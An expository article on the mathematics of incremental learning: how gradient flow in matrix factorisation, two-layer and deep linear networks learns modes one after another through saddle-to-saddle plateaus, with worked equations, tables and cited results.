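# Incremental learning in matrix factorisation, diagonal networks and deep linear networks

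## Why a product of weights learns in steps

In the theory of neural networks, incremental learning means that a model learns the parts of its task one after another. The loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data, stays almost flat for a long stretch (a plateau), drops suddenly, and goes flat again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes such learning curves as piecewise constant, with a new feature appearing at each sharp transition.

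Large networks are too complicated for their training to be solved exactly, but the same staircase appears in some very small models, where a page of algebra can explain it. These models are linear, so the output is the input times a number or a matrix. Unusually, that number or matrix is itself a product of two or more adjustable weights.

### A linear model whose loss is not convex

Suppose a model receives a number x and should return s times x, for some fixed s > 0. Plain linear regression uses one weight w, returns wx, and adjusts w until it equals s. Now replace w by a product ab. The model returns abx, which is still a straight line through the origin, so it can represent exactly the same functions as before. In network terms it has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with nothing nonlinear in between. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is

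L(a, b) = ½(s − ab)²

The loss ½(s − w)² is a parabola in w. It is convex, which means that its value half-way between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. L(a, b) is not convex. When s = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly because their products are 1, but the loss is ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). The perfect fits form the curve ab = 1, which contains infinitely many points, including (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1).

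The slope of the loss is −b(s − ab) in the direction of a and −a(s − ab) in the direction of b. Both vanish at (0, 0), although the fit there is bad. This point is a saddle, meaning that the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Moving away from it with a = b changes the loss to ½(s − a²)², which falls at first, while moving away with a = −b changes it to ½(s + a²)², which rises. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analyse this two-weight case and find a curvature of −s along a = b and +s along a = −b. In their survey of linear networks with any number of layers, every point of zero slope is either a perfect fit or a saddle.

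Near zero, then, each weight's slope contains the other weight as a factor. Two tiny weights give each other tiny slopes, and training crawls.

### The equation for one mode

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step downhill, over and over. Gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. (At a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps.) Descent then becomes a differential equation, which is much easier to solve:

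da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

Under these two equations, a² − b² stays constant because both squares change at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab). Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and are called balanced. Small random weights of the same sign soon become nearly balanced, because near zero the sum a + b grows like e^(st) while the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st).

Write u for the product ab. With balanced weights a² + b² = 2u, so

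du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error, and any least-squares problem has it. The factor 2u comes from the product. It makes growth proportional to what is already there, as in a population of bacteria, and this is in fact the logistic equation of population biology. Starting from a small value u₀, the product first grows like u₀e^(2st), which is invisible on a graph of the loss for as long as u₀e^(2st) is much smaller than s. Then it shoots up, and finally the shrinking error slows it down as it settles at s. Separating the variables and integrating gives the whole curve, an S-shape:

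u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The product u reaches s/2 at t ≈ ln(s/u₀)/(2s). Its rise from 10 to 90 per cent of s takes ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, which does not depend on u₀. A smaller u₀ therefore delays the rise without slowing it. The delay grows only logarithmically, so making u₀ ten times smaller adds about 1.15/s. If u₀ = 0, the weights never leave the saddle.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) express the same fact as a ratio. The transition's share of training time goes to zero as the starting value goes to zero.

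### Several modes at once

A model with many inputs and outputs has a matrix where the small model had a number. Any matrix W splits into a sum of simple pieces,

W = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction q, multiplies it by a strength s, and outputs the result along one direction p. The q's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the p's. Each piece is called a mode. The strengths are the singular values of W, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are their properties. One strong mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

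Suppose the model is a product of two matrices and its inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance. The loss is then half the sum of squared differences between the entries of the product matrix and those of the target. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that if the starting weights line up with the target's singular vectors, the problem separates into independent two-weight problems, one for each mode. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, derived the same equation for a symmetric matrix written as a matrix times its own transpose, starting from a small multiple of the identity.

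So take a target with two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, and start both at the same u₀.

| Start u₀ | Strength s | 10% at time | Half-way | 90% at time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

With the tiny start, the strong mode takes 0.73 units of time to rise and the weak one takes 2.2, and almost nothing changes for about three units between the two rises. The loss begins at ½(9 + 1) = 5, drops to about ½, stays there, and then drops to zero. During this plateau, the product matrix has one large singular value and one close to zero, so it is nearly rank one. The weights are near a second saddle because the first mode has no error left to correct and the second is still too small to grow noticeably. Training that passes close to one saddle after another is called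 saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

With u₀ = 0.01, the rises take just as long, but the waits before them are shorter. The weak mode reaches 10 per cent before the strong mode reaches 90 per cent. The loss curve now bends where the middle plateau was, without going flat.

As the starting value u₀ shrinks, the gap between the half-way times grows with ln(1/u₀), while the duration of each rise stays the same. Any two modes with unequal strengths therefore separate once u₀ is small enough, though nearly equal strengths need an extremely small u₀. If we divide time by ln(1/u₀) and let u₀ go to zero, each S-curve becomes a vertical jump at 1/(2s), which is at 1/6 and 1/2 for the two modes above. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) uses the logistic equation as its running example of such a limit.

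The rule also holds when the initial weights are not aligned with the target. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) set one layer to zero and gave the other random directions and a small scale ρ. After a time c·ln(1/ρ), a model with enough hidden units has recovered the singular values above 1/(2c), the same threshold as in the one-mode formula.

### Plain linear regression has no plateau

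The single weight w follows a simpler equation under gradient flow:

dw/dt = s − w,  so that  s − w(t) = (s − w₀)e^(−t)

Plain regression lacks the factor 2u, so its error decays exponentially and progress is fastest at the start. The error halves every 0.69 units of time, whatever the value of s. Starting from zero, modes of strength 3 and strength 1 both reach 10 per cent of their targets at time 0.11 and 90 per cent at time 2.30. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues compare how long the two models take to bring a mode from a small value ε to within ε of its target. This time is about ln(s/ε) for plain regression and about ln(s/ε)/s for the product of two weights. The product therefore learns stronger modes first, whereas strength hardly affects the time in plain regression.

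Whitened inputs make plain regression look more uniform than it is. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the error decays faster along those directions. But it starts to decay along all of them at once, and different speeds alone give a curve that flattens gradually. A plateau followed by a drop requires something that slows a mode's learning at first and later lets it speed up, as the factor u does.

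### What the starting weights decide

The staircase depends on the initialisation scale, which is the size of the weights at the start of training, and on how equal the modes' starting values are. Wendin and Altafini point out that, once the modes evolve separately, only equal starting values guarantee that they are learned in order from strong to weak. The formula for the half-way time shows how the order can flip. If the mode of strength 3 starts at 0.000001 and the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.1, the weak mode is half-way at time 1.1 and the strong one only at 2.5. If both starting values are ten billion times smaller, the weak mode is half-way at 12.7 and the strong one at 6.3, so the strong mode is first again. An uneven start matters less as the overall scale goes to zero, which is one reason why so many theorems take that limit.

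The steps disappear when one weight starts large. With s = 1 and the two weights starting at (10, 0), their product is zero, as it nearly was before, but a² + b² is now 100 and barely changes. So du/dt is close to 100(s − u), which is plain regression running a hundred times faster. Training ends near (10.0005, 0.1), so the weights move by only about one per cent of their length. Weights that start at (0.001, 0.001) grow a thousandfold, to (1, 1).

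Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the first kind of training "lazy" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Training is lazy when the model behaves throughout like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to it at the starting weights. To test for this with the squared loss, they multiply the initial error by the size of the model's second derivative with respect to the weights, then divide by the square of the size of its first derivative. A result far below 1 means lazy training. The result is 0.01 for the start at (10, 0) and about 500,000 for the start at (0.001, 0.001).

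The opposite of the lazy regime is the rich, or feature-learning, regime, in which the weights change so much that the model's internal features change with them. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, associate the lazy regime with exponential learning curves and the rich one with S-shaped curves. They also stress that the overall size of the weights is not the only factor, since a large difference in size between the layers can also make training lazy. The start at (10, 0) has this imbalance. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, describe the geometry for very wide linear networks. Large random starting weights lie close to a perfect fit and far from any saddle, while the opposite holds for small ones. Likewise, in the two-weight model, (10, 0) is 0.1 from a perfect fit, and (0.001, 0.001) is about 0.001 from the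 saddle at zero.

Lazy training is fast and has strong guarantees, but Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks for image recognition did worse when forced into the lazy regime.

### When the data leave a choice

In the examples so far, the data determine the target completely, so the order of learning matters only if training stops early. It matters more when some data are missing. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 2 and a missing entry in its second. Any value for the missing entry fits the data, but only 4 gives a matrix of rank one. If training builds up the matrix one mode at a time and reaches a perfect fit at rank one, it stops there and fills in 4, even though the loss has no term that favours low rank. A preference that comes from the training method rather than from a penalty in the loss is called an implicit bias. Whether learning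 in steps really produces this bias is a harder question, because incomplete data generally couple the modes, and the separate equations no longer hold.

Researchers have studied this mechanism in models that differ in how much of the target is observed, in depth, and in the form of the weights. Analyses of two-layer and deep linear networks usually assume that the whole target is observed, whereas matrix completion uses only some of its entries and matrix sensing only some weighted sums of entries. Extra layers replace the factor 2u with a different power of u, which changes how u grows during the wait. In diagonal linear networks the weights are vectors multiplied entry by entry, so training switches on single coordinates instead of modes. In tensor factorisation the target is an array with three or more indices. Results for one model do not automatically hold for another, and Berthier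 and Pillaud-Vivien, who analyse diagonal networks, warn against extrapolating from these networks to matrix factorisation.

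## Two-layer linear networks: strong modes first

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, so training changes the product W₂W₁. Theorists knew where this training can stall, but it took them another 24 years to describe how it moves from one stalling point to the next.

### Every stalling point is a choice of modes

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs and at most that many hidden units. If one layer is fixed, the loss is convex in the other, so saddles appear only when both layers are trained. Gradient descent on one layer alone converges exponentially fast.

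For whitened inputs and a target whose modes all have different strengths, their theorem implies that at any point of zero gradient, the product matrix contains some of the target's modes at full strength and none of the others. The loss there is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes, plus a constant that no linear model can remove. A network with h hidden units can hold at most h modes. The points where it holds the h strongest are the only minima, and all other points of zero gradient are saddles.

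In the earlier example with strengths 3 and 1, a network with two hidden units has a third saddle, where the network represents only the weak mode and the loss is 4.5. Training from a tiny, even start bypasses this saddle, with the loss going from 5 to 0.5 to 0. With ten modes and ten hidden units, there are 1,023 saddles, counting all weights with the same product as one. Training that learns the modes in order of strength passes close to only ten of them.

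Baldi and Hornik warned that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle, although simulations suggested that this was unlikely, especially when the weights change after every example or every few examples. In a separate conference paper, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss are harder to leave because they have fewer escape directions. In the example, either mode can grow at the first saddle, but only the weak one can grow at the second.

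*Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) later dropped the conditions on layer sizes and on the invertibility of the data matrices. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with one hidden layer every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. Training that is slightly off such a saddle therefore moves away exponentially fast, as in the two-weight model. Deeper linear networks also have saddles without negative curvature. According to *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026), even these saddles have a path to the global minimum along which the loss always decreases. But training does not necessarily follow such a path, and finding the one it does follow requires solving the equations of motion.

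### Cooperation and competition

Saxe and colleagues did this in 2013 for a class of starting weights. Let C be the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. With whitened inputs, C contains everything about the data that affects training, and it is also the target for the product matrix. Gradient flow becomes

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

The next step is to split C into its modes by singular value decomposition and to rewrite the weights in those terms. For mode i, of strength sᵢ, the vector aᵢ lists the weights from the mode's input direction to each hidden unit, and bᵢ lists the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. Their dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength that the network currently gives to the mode. For two different modes, aᵢ·bⱼ is a leak from the input direction of one to the output direction of the other. In these coordinates the loss is

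½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

and the input weights of mode i follow

daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

with a matching equation for bᵢ. The first term pulls aᵢ towards bᵢ, so the two vectors grow and turn the same way in the space of hidden units. Saxe and colleagues call this cooperation. The remaining terms push aᵢ away from the output weights of all other modes, which they call competition. It stops once different modes occupy perpendicular directions.

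Suppose the mode of strength 3 has already settled, with balanced weights, along one direction in hidden space, while the mode of strength 1 is still tiny. Along that direction, cooperation makes the weak mode's weights grow at rate 1 and competition makes them shrink at rate 3, so they decay. In every other direction they grow at rate 1. The weak mode therefore loses whatever part of its initial weights overlapped with the strong mode, which delays it a little. In a network with a single hidden unit there is no other direction, so the weak mode never appears. If the weak mode had settled first, cooperation would make the strong mode grow at rate 3 along the occupied direction and competition would make it shrink at only rate 1. The strong mode would then grow until it displaced the weak one, which is how a one-unit network leaves the saddle at 4.5.

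### The special start and the conserved quantity

Competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues chose a start without any. They gave each mode its own direction in hidden space, perpendicular to all the others, and laid both aᵢ and bᵢ along it. All leaks then start at zero and stay there, which leaves two lengths for each mode, a and b, that follow the two-weight equations. However, setting up such a start requires the singular value decomposition of C, which is already the answer to the learning problem.

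Saxe and colleagues explain that a² − b² stays constant because of a symmetry in the loss. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, and by Noether's theorem a continuous symmetry of this kind has a corresponding conserved quantity.

The full network has a matrix version. Write E for the remaining error C − W₂W₁. Under gradient flow, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂, so their difference stays constant, whatever the starting weights. This also holds when the inputs are not whitened. Both are Gram matrices. W₁W₁ᵀ contains the dot products between the hidden units' incoming weight vectors, and W₂ᵀW₂ contains those between their outgoing weight vectors. The network is balanced when the two matrices are equal. If all weights start at size ε, the matrices differ by something of size ε², and this difference stays the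 same as the weights grow to size one, so a small start is nearly as good as a balanced one.

An appendix to the 2013 paper relaxes the whitening assumption to let the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, provided those directions are the input directions of the modes. If the variance along a mode's direction is d, the balanced equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − du). The mode then settles at s/d, while its early growth depends on s alone. A mode with s = 3 and d = 3 ends at strength 1 but rises before a mode with s = 2 and d = 1, which ends at 2. The order here depends on each mode's correlation with the output, and may not match the order of their final sizes.

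### A test on data from a tree

To test whether the formula holds from an ordinary random initialisation, Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with 32 hidden units. Its 32 input patterns were orthogonal, and each had 1,000 output features generated from a binary tree with five levels of branching. Each feature starts with a random value at the root and has a 10 per cent chance of flipping along each branch between there and the 32 items at the tips. Neighbouring items therefore differ in about 18 per cent of their features, and items from opposite halves of the tree differ in about 45 per cent. The strongest modes separate the large branches of the tree, while the weakest separate neighbouring items.

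Saxe and colleagues set every mode's starting strength to 0.000001 in the formula. They plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to the 31st, as predicted by the formula and as learned by two simulated networks. One was a linear network started from small random weights. The other had the same shape, but its hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off for large inputs. Both networks learned the modes one after another, close to the predicted curves, but reached the half-way points somewhat late. Saxe and colleagues attributed the delay to competition and, in the tanh network, also to the levelling-off.

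They called the formula a reasonable approximation and cautioned that the match with the tanh network was "likely to be problem dependent". Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights is almost linear. Once its hidden units leave that range, there is no reason to expect the solution to stay accurate. Results from one task that suits a linear model don't establish how nonlinear networks learn in general.

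Saxe and colleagues later applied the same solution to how children acquire concepts. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganisation, and in between, children can firmly believe things that are false. The network learns in a similar way. In the example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, suppose it has learned what the two animals have in common but not yet what separates them. Its output for the canary is then the average of the two animals, which includes half of "can swim". This error disappears as the bird–fish mode rises. The theory matches child development only qualitatively, since it doesn't fit the timing of any particular child's learning.

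### How small a start is small enough?

For balanced networks, a solution that needs no alignment with the target has existed since 1998, when Kenji Fukumizu reduced their training to a matrix Riccati equation, a kind of quadratic differential equation that can be solved in closed form. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, used a solution of this type to work out how small the start has to be. They treat symmetric factorisation, in which the target Y is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues and the model is W = UUᵀ. Gradient flow on U gives

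dW/dt = WY + YW − 2W²

This looks as coupled as before, but the inverse of W, which we can call P, obeys a linear equation:

dP/dt = 2I − YP − PY

Each entry of P evolves independently in the basis of the target's modes. The diagonal entry for mode i converges to 1/sᵢ, and the entry that couples modes i and j decays as e^(−(sᵢ+sⱼ)t). Inverting P gives W at every time t, for any invertible initial W.

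Min and Vidal use the closed form to find time windows in which W lies within a chosen error ε of the target's best approximation of rank k. If α is the initialisation scale of W, the window for rank k runs from ln(C_ε/α)/(2sₖ) to ln(c_ε/α)/(2sₖ₊₁). All the windows exist if α is small enough that

(ln(1/α) + ln c_ε) / (ln(1/α) + ln C_ε) > the largest ratio sₖ₊₁/sₖ

The constants c_ε and C_ε depend on the allowed error and the shape of the initialisation. The left side approaches 1 as α shrinks, so close singular values require a much smaller α. In the simplest case, the initialisation is aligned with the target and gives every mode the value α, so c_ε = ε and C_ε = s₁²/ε. For singular values 3 and 1 and an error of 0.1, α must be below about 0.0033. At α = 0.000001, W is nearly the rank-one approximation from time 3.05 to 5.76. For singular values 3 and 2.7, α must be below about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁸.

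The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so steps can also appear from larger starts. It gives no window between modes of equal strength, and its constants are less favourable when the start is not aligned with the target. The proof needs U to have at least as many columns as rows. Min and Vidal leave narrower factors and a full treatment of two different factors to later work. One way to approach two different factors is to assume the network is balanced and stack W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form one tall matrix Q. The product QQᵀ then obeys a Riccati equation of the same type.

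### When one layer starts larger

Dominé and colleagues solved the two-layer network for starts that are out of balance in a uniform way, with W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equal to a number λ times the identity matrix. They also assume whitened inputs and as many hidden units as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. If the start is aligned with the target as well, one equation for each mode shows the whole range from steps to smooth curves. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the mode's strength u = ab follows

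du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

At λ = 0 this is the logistic equation again. When |λ| is far larger than 2s, training is lazy, as it was from the start at (10, 0), and the error in every mode decays at the same rate |λ|. Between these cases, λ has the same effect as a nonzero starting value of u. A mode that starts at u = 0 can now grow, because one of its weights is nonzero. While u is small it grows like (|λ|/2)·sinh(2st), so the delay before the mode is learned increases only logarithmically with 1/|λ|.

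The imbalance also determines which layer reflects the structure of the task. With λ = 0, both layers finish with singular values √s. With λ = 10 and target strengths 3 and 1, the second layer finishes with singular values 3.29 and 3.18, and the first with 0.91 and 0.31. The two modes therefore have nearly equal values in the larger-weight second layer but differ by a factor of nearly three in the first. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime. When both layers start from large random weights, neither acquires the structure of the task.

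When the input and output dimensions differ, the sign of λ matters too. A network that narrows towards its output becomes lazy if its second layer has much larger weights than its first. If the first layer has much larger weights instead, the network starts out lazy but cannot reach the best fit with its initial features, so it has to change them later. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich phase.

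### The directions settle before the loss moves

Random initial weights are not aligned with the target's modes, yet the decoupled formula fitted randomly initialised networks well. Martin and colleagues worked out in October 2026 how the directions align when the starting scale ρ is small. While all weights are tiny, products of three weights are negligible, so the equations of motion are linear. Each mode's contribution to the product matrix then grows like e^(2st). The scale ρ only multiplies the whole matrix, so it does not affect which way the singular directions turn or how quickly.

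The squared error in separating the k strongest modes from the rest shrinks like e^(−2(sₖ − sₖ₊₁)t). For strengths 3 and 1, it falls by a factor of about 3,000 in two units of time. The strong mode becomes visible only after about ln(1/ρ)/6, or 4.6 units for ρ = 10⁻¹² and 9.2 for ρ = 10⁻²⁴. The singular directions are in place long before then, while the loss is still flat. Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment in 2022.

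Martin and colleagues also let the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units grow in proportion, with the strengths of the modes spread over a continuous range. In simulations with 24 and 96 inputs, the loss approaches a staircase as ρ shrinks, with one drop for each mode. In the high-dimensional limit, the drops become so numerous and small that they merge into a smooth decrease in the total loss. The network still learns the modes from strongest to weakest, as the threshold between learned and unlearned modes moves down through the strengths. Alignment also slows down. Without a gap in strength between the modes to be separated, the guaranteed bound on the error falls only like 1/t instead of exponentially.

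These results assume whitened inputs, an output layer initialised at exactly zero, and fewer hidden units than inputs. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the corresponding initialisation has no alignment phase, because the singular directions never move. Martin and colleagues have not proved that early alignment occurs without whitening, but they expect it to, because the input correlations enter only through terms that are negligible while the weights are tiny.

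### Steps from a start that is not small

In *Gradient descent in matrix factorization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask what remains of the steps when the starting weights do not shrink as the matrix grows. They study symmetric factorisation with a factor X that has only r columns, so XXᵀ can capture at most the r strongest modes. An earlier guarantee they cite requires a starting scale below roughly d^(−3κ²), where d is the size of the matrix and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest relevant gap between eigenvalues. In their example, d is 4,000 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, and then values falling evenly from 0.3 to zero. The smallest relevant gap is 0.2, so κ is 5 and the bound is about 10⁻²⁷⁰.

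With a scale of 0.5 and two columns, the error curve still had flat and steep stretches, and the eigenvalue 1 was learned before the eigenvalue 0.5. The initial weights are large in total, but their length is spread over 4,000 directions. The strongest mode's share of XXᵀ begins at about 0.0001, so each mode still has a long way to grow. This is why the result doesn't contradict the rule that large weights make training lazy.

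Chen and colleagues prove that the leading modes converge exponentially fast once they have passed a certain size, even if the weaker ones are still near a saddle. The theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps, but for this example it requires a step size of at most 0.0004, and the experiment used 0.1. It also requires the r + 1 largest eigenvalues to be distinct.

No one has yet bounded the time that training spends near each saddle. Chen and colleagues show that this time is finite for almost every initialisation. To conclude that training as a whole is fast, they have to assume that the time near each saddle grows no faster than the logarithm of d.

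## Deep linear networks: how depth sharpens the steps

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, so its product matrix is W = W_N⋯W₂W₁. It can represent only linear maps, however many layers it has, but each extra layer adds another small factor at the start of training, which changes how the modes grow. With three or more layers, the modes stay small for longer and then rise abruptly. They also rise at separate times from starting weights that would blur the steps in a two-layer network.

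### The growth equation

The simplest deep network has one unit in every layer. Suppose its N weights all equal w, their product is σ = w^N, and the target is s. The slope in the direction of each weight contains the product of the other N − 1 weights, so

dw/dt = w^(N−1)(s − σ)

A small change in w changes σ by Nw^(N−1) times as much. Multiplying the two and replacing w by σ^(1/N) gives

dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N)(s − σ)

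For N = 1 this is plain regression, and for N = 2 it is the logistic equation.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the same power of σ for full matrices. Their result holds for any analytic loss (one with a convergent power series around every point), as long as the weights are balanced. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix. By the product rule, dW/dt is a sum of N terms, one for the movement of each layer. The term for layer j is −AAᵀGBᵀB, where A is the product of the layers after it and B the product of the layers before it. In a balanced network, neighbouring layers have matching Gram matrices, so these long products collapse into powers:

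AAᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N),  BᵀB = (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N)

Now take a singular value σ of W, with output direction p and input direction q, and multiply each term by pᵀ on the left and by q on the right. WWᵀ stretches p by σ², and WᵀW stretches q by σ². The exponents add up to 2(N−1)/N for every layer, so the N terms are equal:

dσ/dt = −Nσ^(2−2/N) · pᵀGq

The rotations of p and q contribute nothing to the growth of σ because a unit vector can only move at right angles to itself. The factor −pᵀGq is the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows. For whitened inputs and a mode aligned with the target, it equals s − σ, as in the one-unit network. For a given W, depth affects the growth of σ only through the factor Nσ^(2−2/N).

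### From exponential to power-law escape

While σ is much smaller than s, the error s − σ is close to s. With two layers, σ then grows as σ₀e^(2st), where σ₀ is its starting value. With three or more layers, a negative power of σ falls in a straight line:

σ^(−(1−2/N)) = σ₀^(−(1−2/N)) − (N − 2)st

The right-hand side reaches zero at a finite time, when this approximate σ would be infinite. The real σ levels off near s, so this time marks the mode's take-off. For two layers, we can use the time when the exponential reaches 1 as the take-off time.

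| Layers | Take-off time | In terms of the layer weight w₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/σ₀)/(2s) | ln(1/w₀)/s |
| 3 | σ₀^(−1/3)/s | 1/(w₀s) |
| 4 | σ₀^(−1/2)/(2s) | 1/(2w₀²s) |

With two layers, every doubling of σ takes equally long, but with three, the growth rate relative to size is 3sσ^(1/3), which increases with σ, so each doubling takes only 79 per cent as long as the one before. A deep network therefore spends most of the wait close to its starting weights. The loss surface is also flatter near zero, because moving all weights together from zero to w lowers the loss by only about sw^N, and w³ is much smaller than w² when w is small.

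If s = 1 and all weights start at 0.01, take-off comes at time 4.6 with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four. Starting the weights at 0.001 instead raises these times to 6.9, 1,000 and 500,000.

### Two modes in a race

Suppose two modes of strengths 1 and 0.5 both start at σ₀ = 0.0001. With two layers, the strong mode has grown by a factor of 10,000 when it takes off. The weak mode grows at half the exponential rate, so by then it has grown by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.01. With three layers, when the strong mode takes off, half the time before the weak mode's own take-off has passed. The weak mode's σ^(−1/3) has halved, so its σ has grown by a factor of 2³ = 8, to 0.0008.

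With N ≥ 3 layers and strengths s₁ > s₂, the weak mode has grown by a factor of (1 − s₂/s₁)^(−N/(N−2)) by the time the strong mode is learned. This factor does not depend on the initial scale σ₀, whereas with two layers it grows without bound as σ₀ shrinks. Arora and colleagues found a similar upper limit for a matrix fitted to a single measurement, and the limit was lower for deeper networks. This result is consistent with their matrix-completion experiments, where deeper factorisations favoured low rank more strongly.

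Solving the growth equation without the small-σ approximation gives these times for σ₀ = 0.0001:

| Layers | Strength | 10% at time | Half-way | 90% at time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 43.0 |

The rises take about as long at both depths. But with two layers, the weak mode starts to rise only 0.6 units of time after the strong mode finishes, and the loss curve merely bends between the two rises. With three layers, the gap is 16.4 units, and the bend becomes a long plateau.

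The difference is even clearer when the modes have similar strengths. With strengths 1 and 0.9, the weak mode in a two-layer network has reached σ₀^0.1 when the strong mode takes off, so keeping it below 0.1 requires σ₀ to be near 10⁻¹⁰. In a three-layer network it has reached 1,000σ₀, so a σ₀ of 10⁻⁴ is enough.

### How small a start each depth needs

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved a general version of this comparison. They count two modes as learned incrementally if, at some moment, the stronger has reached a fraction s of its target while the weaker is still below a fraction f of its own, for chosen values s > 3/4 and f < 1/4. If r is the ratio of the stronger mode's strength to the weaker's, the largest σ₀ that allows this shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) for two layers, but only like (r − 1)^(N/(N−2)) for N ≥ 3 layers.

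The take-off times explain both laws. At every depth, a mode's take-off time is roughly proportional to 1/s. If the strong mode takes off at time T, the weak one takes off about (r − 1)T later. The steps are distinct if this gap is longer than the rises, which last about two units of time for strengths near 1. So T must be at least roughly 2/(r − 1), whatever the depth. In a two-layer network, T grows only with ln(1/σ₀), so σ₀ must be exponentially small for T to be that long. In a deeper network, T grows as a power of 1/σ₀.

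For strengths 1 and 0.9 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the exact solutions give a threshold of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for two layers and 10⁻⁴ for three, so the individual weights start at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.05. The strong mode reaches 90 per cent at time 22.5 in the two-layer network and 20.8 in the three-layer one. Depth therefore saves hardly any time for a given degree of separation, but it allows the initial weights to be of ordinary size.

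Adding a third layer provides most of this advantage. The exponent N/(N − 2) is 3 for three layers and 2 for four, and it approaches 1 as depth increases.

Gissin and colleagues studied a model in which each coordinate is the Nth power of one weight. They showed that a product of N matrices follows the same equation as this model if every matrix starts as the same multiple of the identity and the data determine the whole target. They also proved that the exponential condition for two layers still holds when gradient descent takes finite steps, but they did not prove an equivalent result for deeper models. The two-layer equation also describes one nonlinear model, in which the hidden units square their inputs, the output is the sum of the hidden units, and the loss is the variance of the error instead of its mean square.

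### The escape from zero without balance

The growth equation assumes balanced weights, but small random weights are not balanced relative to their size. They become nearly balanced only after they grow, which happens late in the waiting period in a deep network. Jacot and colleagues avoided the assumption by tracking the weights instead of the product matrix.

They first asked what counts as a small start in a wide network. Suppose each hidden layer has h units and the random weights have variance h^(−γ). As γ rises past 1, the network goes from starting near a perfect fit to starting near a saddle. When γ is above 1, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks like h^(−(γ−1)/2) as the network widens, while the distance to the nearest perfect fit stays roughly constant. With γ = 2, a network with 100 times as many units starts about ten times closer to a saddle.

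With three or more layers, not all weights need to be zero at this saddle. Setting just the first and last layers to zero makes every slope zero, because each layer's slope contains at least one of those two layers as a factor. This changes a number of weights proportional to h, each of typical size h^(−γ/2), which gives the distance above.

Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 units per layer. As the networks widened, the plateaus disappeared for γ below 1, kept roughly the same length at γ = 1 and grew longer for γ above 1. With small initial weights (γ above 1), training time therefore grows without limit as width increases.

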